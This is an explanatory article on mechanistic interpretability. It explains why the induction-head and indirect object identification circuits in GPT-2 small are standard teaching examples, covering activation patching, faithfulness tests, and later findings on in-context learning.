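# Why induction heads and indirect object identification became the standard teaching circuits in interpretability

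## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights and intermediate values to try to work out the algorithm that produces its outputs. Two small circuits that researchers described in 2021 and 2022, induction heads and indirect object identification (IOI), were still on the summer 2026 topic list of ARENA, a London training programme for AI safety engineers. An induction head continues a repeated sequence, so that after "A B ... A" the model becomes more likely to output "B". The IOI circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Both tasks are simple, and the models in these exercises were far out of date by 2026. Newcomers still start with these circuits largely because of what a circuit is and how little a beginner needs to test one.

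### The parts of a language model

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome". The same prompt can illustrate the parts of a circuit.

The model cuts the text into tokens, which are often but not always whole words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that one Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum", and that other models cut the text differently. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds to that vector. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a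 later layer cancels it. At the position of "in", the stream starts out holding little more than that word, and by the last layer it has to hold something that favours "Rome".

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one, and the work of each head splits into two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key part settles where the information comes from. The head computes a query from the stream at "in" and a key from the stream at every position so far, and the match between query and key gives each position a weight, with the weights summing to one. The output-value part settles what the head does with the positions it attends to: it multiplies the stream at each of them by a fixed matrix and adds the weighted results to the stream at "in". In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on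 the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X_{\le i}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $X_{\le i}$ stacks the streams up to position $i$, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Suppose some head at "in" puts most of its weight on "Colosseum". The matrix $W_{QK}$ explains why it attends there, and $W_{OV}$ explains what difference that makes. Elhage and colleagues offer a thought experiment for keeping the two apart: run the model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified attention-only models they studied, the second run is just a linear function of the tokens.

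The other kind of component, the MLP layer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. Because it can't move information between positions, whatever reaches "in" from "Colosseum" must travel through an attention head, though an MLP layer may well look up the city before or after the move. MLP layers have also been harder to understand. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their models partly because they had made much less progress on them, and called the omission a major weakness of their work.

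At the end, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at "in" into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities. Because every component only ever added to the stream, the logits break up into a sum:

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_{\text{in}} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big) W_U$$

One can therefore ask how much a single head contributed directly to "Rome". (GPT-2 rescales the stream just before this step, so anyone doing the sum has to allow for the scaling.)

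Circuit researchers usually track a difference between two logits, here "Rome" minus "Paris". A logit difference of 3 means that the model gives "Rome" about 20 times the probability of "Paris", since $e^3 \approx 20$. The difference does not measure how likely the model was to predict a city name in the first place. Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the IOI score likewise measures which of two names the model rates as more likely, given that it predicts a name at all. Narrowing the question this way makes it much easier to answer with a handful of components.

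### Why GPT-2 small

The usual subject of these exercises is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. The model card on Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page lists 124 million parameters, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. At four bytes a parameter, the model takes up about half a gigabyte, which fits comfortably on a free notebook, a web page such as Google's Colab where people run Python code on a borrowed machine. The tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines* loads the model with one line of code, and its readers need no hardware beyond a free Colab account. Wei (2025), in *Train a GPT2 model with JAX on TPU for free*, also builds and pretrains a GPT-2 model on free chips from Colab and Kaggle.

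Model size affects compute as well as memory. Circuit experiments run the model again for every component they test, so the number of runs grows quickly. One sweep in the *50 Lines* tutorial covers 13 depths and 12 token positions, which makes 156 runs for a single pair of prompts, and checking whether the result holds for other prompts takes more. A student can do this repeatedly on GPT-2 small but would need a compute budget to do it on a model hundreds of times the size.

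### What counts as a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the IOI circuit, treats the whole model as a graph. The nodes are the terms in its computation, such as attention heads, neurons and embeddings, and the edges carry one term's output to another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. For the Colosseum sentence, it might consist of an MLP layer acting at "Colosseum", a head that carries the result to "in", and the connections from there to the logits.

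The word "circuit" used to have a finer-grained meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier and defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. They defined a feature as a direction, meaning a combination of neurons in a layer that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. The weights connecting an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one formed a five-by-five grid, with strong positive values arranged in the shape of the curve, so the algorithm could be read directly from the weights.

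Defining a circuit as a subgraph of attention heads does not tell us what each head represents. A head can serve several purposes, and learning that it matters for "Rome" does not show what information it carries. Reading its weights directly is also hard. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the full table of one head's effects, from every possible input token to every possible output token, would have about 2.5 billion entries. The advantage of this coarser definition is that it provides a finite list of components to test. A beginner can try each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, whereas researchers would first have to discover the model's features before they could list them.

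Nanda calls "circuit" a fuzzy term in the glossary, but distinguishes end-to-end circuits, which run from the input text to the output prediction. Induction and IOI are both end-to-end, whereas the curve circuits end in a neuron inside the network, so someone still has to argue about what that neuron represents. End-to-end circuits are useful for teaching because students can check the explanation against the word the model predicts.

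### Ablation, patching and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on receiving something close to the usual output. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead replaced each output with its average over a set of reference prompts. For example, an average over many sentences that name landmarks would remove the information about *which* landmark the prompt names but keep the information that it names one.

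Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved version. The experimenter then measures how far the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". A large shift means the activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

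The *50 Lines* tutorial gives an example from GPT-2 small. After "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex", the surname "Hart" is among the model's most likely continuations. The tutorial patches the residual stream at the position of "Hart", about halfway through the model's layers, with the value from a run where the surname was "Carroll". "Carroll" then appears near the top of the predictions and "Hart" drops to rank 1,920. This shows that at that depth the surname was still at its original position, and a later head had yet to move it.

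The choice of the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model stores the language of the prompt, while patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show what selects the kind of answer. Patching cannot detect a component that behaves identically on both prompts, even if that component is necessary. The results hold only for the kind of prompts the experimenter used.

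The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from a prompt that lacks the behaviour into one that has it (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs. Copying the other way (denoising) shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If component C gives the right answer only when A *and* B are both intact, corrupting either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring just one doesn't bring the answer back, so denoising misses both. If A *or* B is enough, denoising finds both and noising misses both. This second case occurs in GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that take over part of the IOI task when an experimenter removes the main ones.

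Ordinary patching also affects everything downstream of the patch. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, sends the altered value only along chosen connections, while every other component that reads from the patched one still receives the original value. This distinguishes a head that affects the logits directly from one that affects them only through another head. Path patching therefore shows how the components identified by the first two methods are connected.

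Ferrando and colleagues note that circuit analysis requires researchers, among other things, to design prompt templates and a matching set of altered prompts, and then to use their judgement to pick out the important subgraph. A course that reuses an already analysed task gets the templates, the altered prompts and a known circuit for students to check their results against.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's performance. The experimenter keeps the circuit's components running, replaces the other components' outputs with their averages, and computes the mean logit difference over many prompts. This mean is written $F(C)$ for the circuit and $F(M)$ for the full model. Wang and colleagues report the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, which should be small. Their IOI circuit reaches 87% of the full model's mean logit difference.

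The 87% score reflects the chosen heads working with every MLP layer in the model, because Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers in this test. The score also depends on the average activations that replace the removed heads' outputs, so a different set of reference prompts could give the same circuit a different score. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit includes every component the model uses for the task. If a model runs two copies of a mechanism in parallel, either copy on its own will look faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore also test for completeness by removing the same components from the circuit and the model, then checking whether the two still behave alike.

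### What makes a circuit a standard teaching circuit

A standard teaching circuit is one that courses and tutorials use by default as the worked example of circuit analysis. A circuit could be thoroughly understood and widely cited but not be standard in this sense, because nobody sets it as an exercise. If a course offered five circuits on equal terms, none of them would be standard in that course.

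Four kinds of document bear on whether a circuit qualifies:

- **Syllabi.** The call for applicants to ARENA's autumn 2026 round names both circuits again. This is fairly weak evidence taken singly, since a topic on a list may take up two days or twenty minutes.
- **Exercises.** The sample of course material in ARENA's call for its summer round is a replication of the IOI paper. Exercises count for more than syllabi, because somebody has written solutions and students spend hours on them.
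- **Demo notebooks.** TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, the beginner's page for the open-source library behind most circuit exercises, recommends the main demo first and then a notebook analysing IOI. The guide *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends a tutorial on the library and induction heads, with loading GPT-2 small in Colab as a bonus.
- **Problem lists.** Lists of open problems show which circuits a newcomer is supposed to know already and build on.

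These sources are not fully independent. Nanda co-wrote the 2021 paper that named induction heads, wrote the glossary that presents both circuits as well-understood examples, and created TransformerLens. Agreement between the glossary and a demo notebook may therefore reflect one person's taste. ARENA's syllabus is stronger evidence because a separate organisation chose it, although its description of the interpretability week also credits Nanda's work.

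## The induction circuit

Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in a model with two layers of attention and no MLP layers, which was small enough for them to work out the algorithm from the weights. The circuit consists of two attention heads, one in each layer. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* gives the example of a news article about Michael Jordan. Many surnames could follow "Michael", but once "Michael Jordan" has appeared, the circuit makes the model much more likely to predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael".

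### How two heads continue a pattern

Call "Michael" A and "Jordan" B. The text runs "A B ... A", and the model has to predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one just before it and copies across a record of the token there. The residual stream at B now holds two pieces of information: this token is B, and the token before it was A.
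2. In the second layer, the *induction head* computes a query at the second A and a key at every position so far. Its key weights read the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B amounts to "the token before this one was A". The query matches that key, and most of the attention goes to B.
3. The output-value part of the induction head copies B. It adds a vector to the stream at the second A that raises the logit of B.

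If A has not appeared before, the head mostly attends to the first token of the text and adds very little. The circuit depends on the one-position shift in the keys. Without it, the head would match A with A and attend to the first A instead of the B that follows it.

The algebra shows where the shift comes from. Let $t_i$ be the row vector that picks out the token at position $i$, and $W_E$ the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. If the previous-token head $p$ puts all its attention one position back, the stream at position $j$ after the first layer is

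$$x_j = t_j W_E + t_{j-1} W_E W_{OV}^{p} + \dots$$

The induction head $h$ scores position $j$ from position $i$ by $x_i W_{QK}^{h} x_j^{\top}$, up to a constant. Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms, and one of them compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$:

$$t_i\, W\, t_{j-1}^{\top}, \qquad W = W_E\, W_{QK}^{h}\, (W_{OV}^{p})^{\top}\, W_E^{\top}$$

$W$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If its diagonal entries are large and the others small, the score is high when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues write the term as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{p} \otimes W$. The identity $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves the query side in place, and $A^{p}$, the attention pattern of the previous-token head, shifts the key side by one position. They call this K-composition, because the earlier head feeds the later head's keys. Copying depends on another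 vocabulary-sized matrix, $W_E W_{OV}^{h} W_U$, which also needs large diagonal entries so that attending to B raises the logit of B.

These matrices are too big to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. The identity matrix, which copies perfectly, has only positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many negative ones as positive. Every induction head in their model came out strongly positive for both matching and copying. They had identified these heads by their strong composition with the previous-token head, which does not by itself make the eigenvalues positive, so the eigenvalues were an independent test. The test does not prove that a head always copies, since a matrix with all-positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

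The head picks out B more sharply when the matching position scores much higher than the others. Suppose the match scores 10 and 99 other positions score 0. The softmax then gives the match a weight of $e^{10}/(e^{10}+99)$, or 99.6%. If the match scores only 3, its weight drops to about 17% and the rest goes to positions that don't match. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can make use of this spread. With very large weights, the circuit counts exact matches, and the "A B ... A" rule is this limiting case. With smaller weights, it also uses evidence from shorter matches and from the context as a whole.

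One layer isn't enough because all the heads in a layer read the same stream. In a one-layer model, the key at B can reflect only B and its position, since no earlier head has added information about A. Such a head can learn a fixed association between three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, such as predicting "mind" when the current token is "in" and "keep" appeared earlier. The head stores the link from "keep" to "in" separately from the link from "keep" to "mind". If it raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", it must also raise that of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". One-layer models copy a great deal (10 of the 12 heads in one of them were copying heads), but they copy tokens to wherever those tokens are generally plausible, whereas an induction head uses what followed A in this particular text.

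Real models are less tidy. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version shows two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2 may also produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of "pointer arithmetic" in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its *position*, and the induction head's query then moves that position forward by one. Here the earlier head feeds the query instead of the key. A student who correctly identifies an induction head in GPT-2 small could therefore be wrong to explain it by K-composition.

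*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had worked at Redwood Research, warns that "induction head" can mean either a mechanism in two-layer attention-only models or a behaviour on repeated random tokens. Different evidence supports each definition, and people who cite the papers do not always distinguish the two.

### The repeated-token test

The behavioural definition comes with a simple test, in which a few lines of code draw 50 tokens at random, repeat the sequence once and run the model on all 100.

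The loss on a token, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the tokens are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$ nats per token. No model can do better on average in the first half, because earlier random tokens carry no information about later ones. A model trained on natural text will usually do worse, since it gives most of its probability to continuations that would make sense. In the second half, a model can predict every token but the first by copying. A perfect copier would have a loss of 10.8 nats on that first token, when nothing yet shows that a repeat has begun, and zero on the other 49, for an average of about 0.2 nats.

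The TransformerLens notebook runs ten such sequences through GPT-2 small. It plots the loss at each position and gives no averages for the two halves, but describes the model as going "from terrible to very good at the halfway point". For comparison, GPT-2 small's loss on a paragraph of the library's documentation is 4.2 nats per token. The notebook draws only from token numbers 1,000 to 9,999, so a model could get its loss in the first half down to $\ln 9{,}000$, or 9.1 nats, by spreading its predictions evenly over that range. Drawing from the whole vocabulary can cause trouble. A tutorial for Penzai, another library for inspecting models, notes that uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Google's Gemma.

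A fall in loss shows that the model copies, but not which heads are responsible. For that, Olsson and colleagues use a *prefix-matching score*, the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to. With a block of 50 tokens, the target is always 49 places back. The token at position 51 repeats the one at position 1, and position 2 holds what came next. For head $h$ on one sequence,

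$$S(h) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=51}^{100} a^{h}_{i,\,i-49}$$

where $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. In GPT-2 small, head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely highly. On a plot of its attention, with a row for each position attending and a column for each position attended to, the score shows up as a diagonal stripe. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ran the test on eight small open models and found scores from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head.

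An induction head must both score highly on prefix matching and raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower that logit.

### From copying to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers measure it either by few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model completes a task correctly after seeing several worked examples in the prompt, or by how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues used the second measure, comparing the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th.

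They studied 34 models over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their case has six parts, and they rated each part by how well it supports the claim that induction heads do *most* of the work:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
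| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to help with in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models behave alike | – | – | Analogy |

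The change in training is abrupt. In every model with more than one layer, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions before and after the change on the opening of *Harry Potter*. The models got better at finishing "Dursleys", which had appeared before. They got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", which is the mistake an induction head would make, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

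To go beyond correlation, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number the model learns, and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. This gives a single head the shifted key that normally requires an earlier layer. One-layer models then went through the abrupt change, which they otherwise never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. The experiment supports the explanation of why induction needs two layers. It also shows that a shifted key is enough to produce the jump in small models, though it does not rule out other mechanisms in large ones.

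Ablations are the strongest evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passes the test on random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, and also helps to translate. As the model processes a French or German sentence, the head attends to the next word in the earlier English version. Another head handles lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines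 of the right type. Both heads seem to match things *similar* to A. The same mechanism could do this if it read more abstract features from the residual stream, but the researchers could not check this in the weights.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its evidence for large models "preliminary and indirect." The study had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could look simultaneous when they weren't. The abrupt change might also mark the point at which models first learn to combine heads across layers. Induction heads might then be just the easiest combination to spot, and larger models have room for many others.

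They also found that after the abrupt change, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model have nearly the same gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. The large model predicts better everywhere, but gains most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. Since this measure barely distinguishes the two models, it probably doesn't capture what makes large models good at learning tasks from examples.

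### What later ablations found

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested few-shot accuracy directly to compare induction heads with function-vector (FV) heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as translating a word. To find FV heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task, then patched in each head's average output from intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's FV score.

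They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small, and took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5–15%. The scores still correlate, and in most models FV heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some FV heads.

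Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the ablations in two ways. They first took the top 1–20% of heads on each score, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with 10 worked examples per prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, as earlier studies had found, but removing FV heads lowered it even more. They then repeated the ablations but spared the top 2% of FV heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy sharply. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

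The order reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the gap between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing FV heads did, although the difference shrank as model size increased. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. That seems right, and it means the 2022 ablation results can still be valid even though the broad reading of them is wrong.

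In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design. One was an ordinary transformer, one grew during training by duplicating its own layers, and one ran the same block of layers twice. In all three, FV heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy, and induction heads mattered more for the gap between early and late tokens. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did for both measures, so size is not the only thing that determines how much a model relies on them.

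Yin and Steinhardt also studied training in seven Pythia models, where induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads started out as induction heads, but no FV heads turned into induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) offers some evidence against a strong version of this idea. Its training method, HAPAX, leaves out the loss on any token that an induction circuit could predict, so the model gets little reward for copying. Performance on random repeated sequences fell by 66%, or by 89% in a stricter variant, and the models developed fewer and weaker induction heads. They still learned few-shot tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Since some induction heads remained, the experiment does not show that a model could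 learn these tasks without any.

Other work complicates the account of copying. *Reading Without a Reader* separately zeroed the top induction head and the MLP layer at the same depth in small models. The MLP layer mattered as much as the head or more. In the smallest Pythia model, zeroing the MLP layer cut the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy word meanings. Removing the token-copying heads from Llama-2-7b destroyed its ability to repeat nonsense.

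The two-head mechanism still holds for small attention-only models, and the repeated-token test still finds induction heads in much larger ones. The evidence also still supports the claim that these heads help models predict tokens late in a long text, but it no longer supports the claim that they drive most few-shot learning in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, limits its causal claim about in-context learning to the attention-only model and adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

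### Why the circuit is easy to teach

These corrections don't make the circuit harder to use as a first exercise. The rule fits on one line, so students can predict the attention pattern before they run anything. In a two-layer attention-only model, they can also check the explanation against the weights.

The induction test uses meaningless sequences of random tokens, so a model can't complete them from memorized text, and the experimenter needs no sentence templates. With ordinary text, a model might complete "Michael Jordan" because the name appeared thousands of times in its training data, and the experimenter has to design prompts that rule this out. Indirect object identification (IOI), whose circuit includes induction heads, does need templates.

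The stripe is easy to see, and a beginner can recognise it before learning to patch activations. Induction heads also turn up almost everywhere, so a student who finds no stripe most likely has a bug in their code. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in every ordinary model they trained with more than one layer, and the TransformerLens notebook repeats its search on a smaller relative of GPT-2 by changing little more than the model's name.

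## The indirect object identification circuit

The IOI circuit is larger and less tidy than the induction circuit, and it includes some induction heads. Wang and colleagues, then at Redwood Research, found it in GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary web text. They inferred the algorithm by intervening on one head after another, whereas Elhage and colleagues had read the induction circuit's algorithm from the weights.

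### The task and a three-step rule

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject of the last clause and Mary is the indirect object. Both names are already in the sentence, so the model only has to choose between them. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random single-token names, places and objects. Each template has two versions, one with the indirect object first, as here (ABBA), and one with the subject first (BABA).

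Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". It gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name had an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest went to words other than the two names.

A simple rule is enough to solve the task:

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
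2. Drop any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The rule works because these templates always repeat the subject and never the indirect object. It does not depend on who gives what to whom.

To test whether GPT-2 small follows the rule, the researchers needed comparison prompts where the rule doesn't apply. They used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Averaging a head's output over these prompts for each template keeps the information about grammar and removes the information about repetition. An earlier version of the work averaged over ordinary IOI prompts instead. Those always repeat a name, so the averages still contained the information that *some* name was repeated, and removing the heads that detect repetition seemed to have very little effect.

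### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. At each stage, they replaced one head's output with its output on a prompt containing three different names, but only along the paths to components they already understood, and measured how much the logit difference fell. They label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

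Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 directly favour "Mary" at the final word "to". On average they put 59% of their attention on the indirect object. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads *name movers*. Two more heads, the *negative name movers* 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

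Something must direct the name movers to "Mary" rather than "John". Since a head's query determines where it attends, Wang and colleagues next patched paths into the name movers' queries and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, that influence them. At "to", these heads put about half their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched them, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Wang and colleagues call the four heads *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for subject.

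The S-inhibition heads rely on what earlier heads have written at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the researchers named *duplicate-token heads*, attend from there to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word *after* the first "John", as induction heads do. Both also pass the repeated-token test, and 5.5 is the head with the bright diagonal stripe. These induction heads depend on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that the word before it was "John". The researchers found that this link runs through the induction heads' keys, with no significant effect through their queries. For this task, the evidence favours the mechanism from the two-layer model over the pointer arithmetic that others have reported in GPT-2.

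An induction head at the second "John" would normally raise the probability of "went". In the IOI circuit, its output matters because the S-inhibition heads use it to detect that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes this.

They then removed all three name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other late heads made up for the loss. From the heads that did not already belong to another class, the researchers kept the eight with the largest effects and called them *backup name movers*. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and the other two favour "John".

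From top to bottom, the table follows the two names through the model.

| Class | Heads | Act at | Attend mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Send a similar signal by another route |
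| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | Help to make up for missing name movers |

Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have more diffuse attention patterns than the others in their classes, and they act mainly through the S-inhibition heads' keys.

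The table adds up to 26 heads, the number in the preprint. In the abstract of the 2023 conference version, Wang and colleagues give 28 heads, also in seven classes, without explaining the change. Which heads count as part of the circuit is partly a matter of judgement. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues describe their selection of backup heads as arbitrary and add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

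### The position signal and the token signal

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers with either of two signals. A token signal would carry the name itself, so that the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal would carry a location, so that they attend less to whichever name is there.

To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause keeps the token signal, because John is still the giver, but reverses the position signal. Combining such changes gave six mean logit differences:

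| | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough on its own to make the model prefer "John", while reversing the token signal only weakens its preference for "Mary". The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

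Here each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference.

The position signal seems to be relative. Lengthening the start of the sentence while keeping the two "John"s the same distance apart left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57. The signal also seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching those heads from sentences with a reversed position signal caused at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching them from sentences with different names in the same places caused less than 8% of it. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend there directly.

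### How the circuit did on its first tests

The 26 heads alone come within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, which gives the 87% faithfulness score. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, comes within 0.1. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the smaller circuit, even though it leaves out heads that clearly affect the output. The omission shows up only when the researchers remove the name movers, because the full model has backup heads that can take over and the 13-head circuit doesn't.

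Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test to catch such omissions. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random heads or a whole class at a time. It did badly when they used a greedy search to find the heads whose removal would produce the largest difference between the circuit and the full model. That difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). The search found sets that mixed several classes, such as heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and the researchers could not explain why these combinations mattered.

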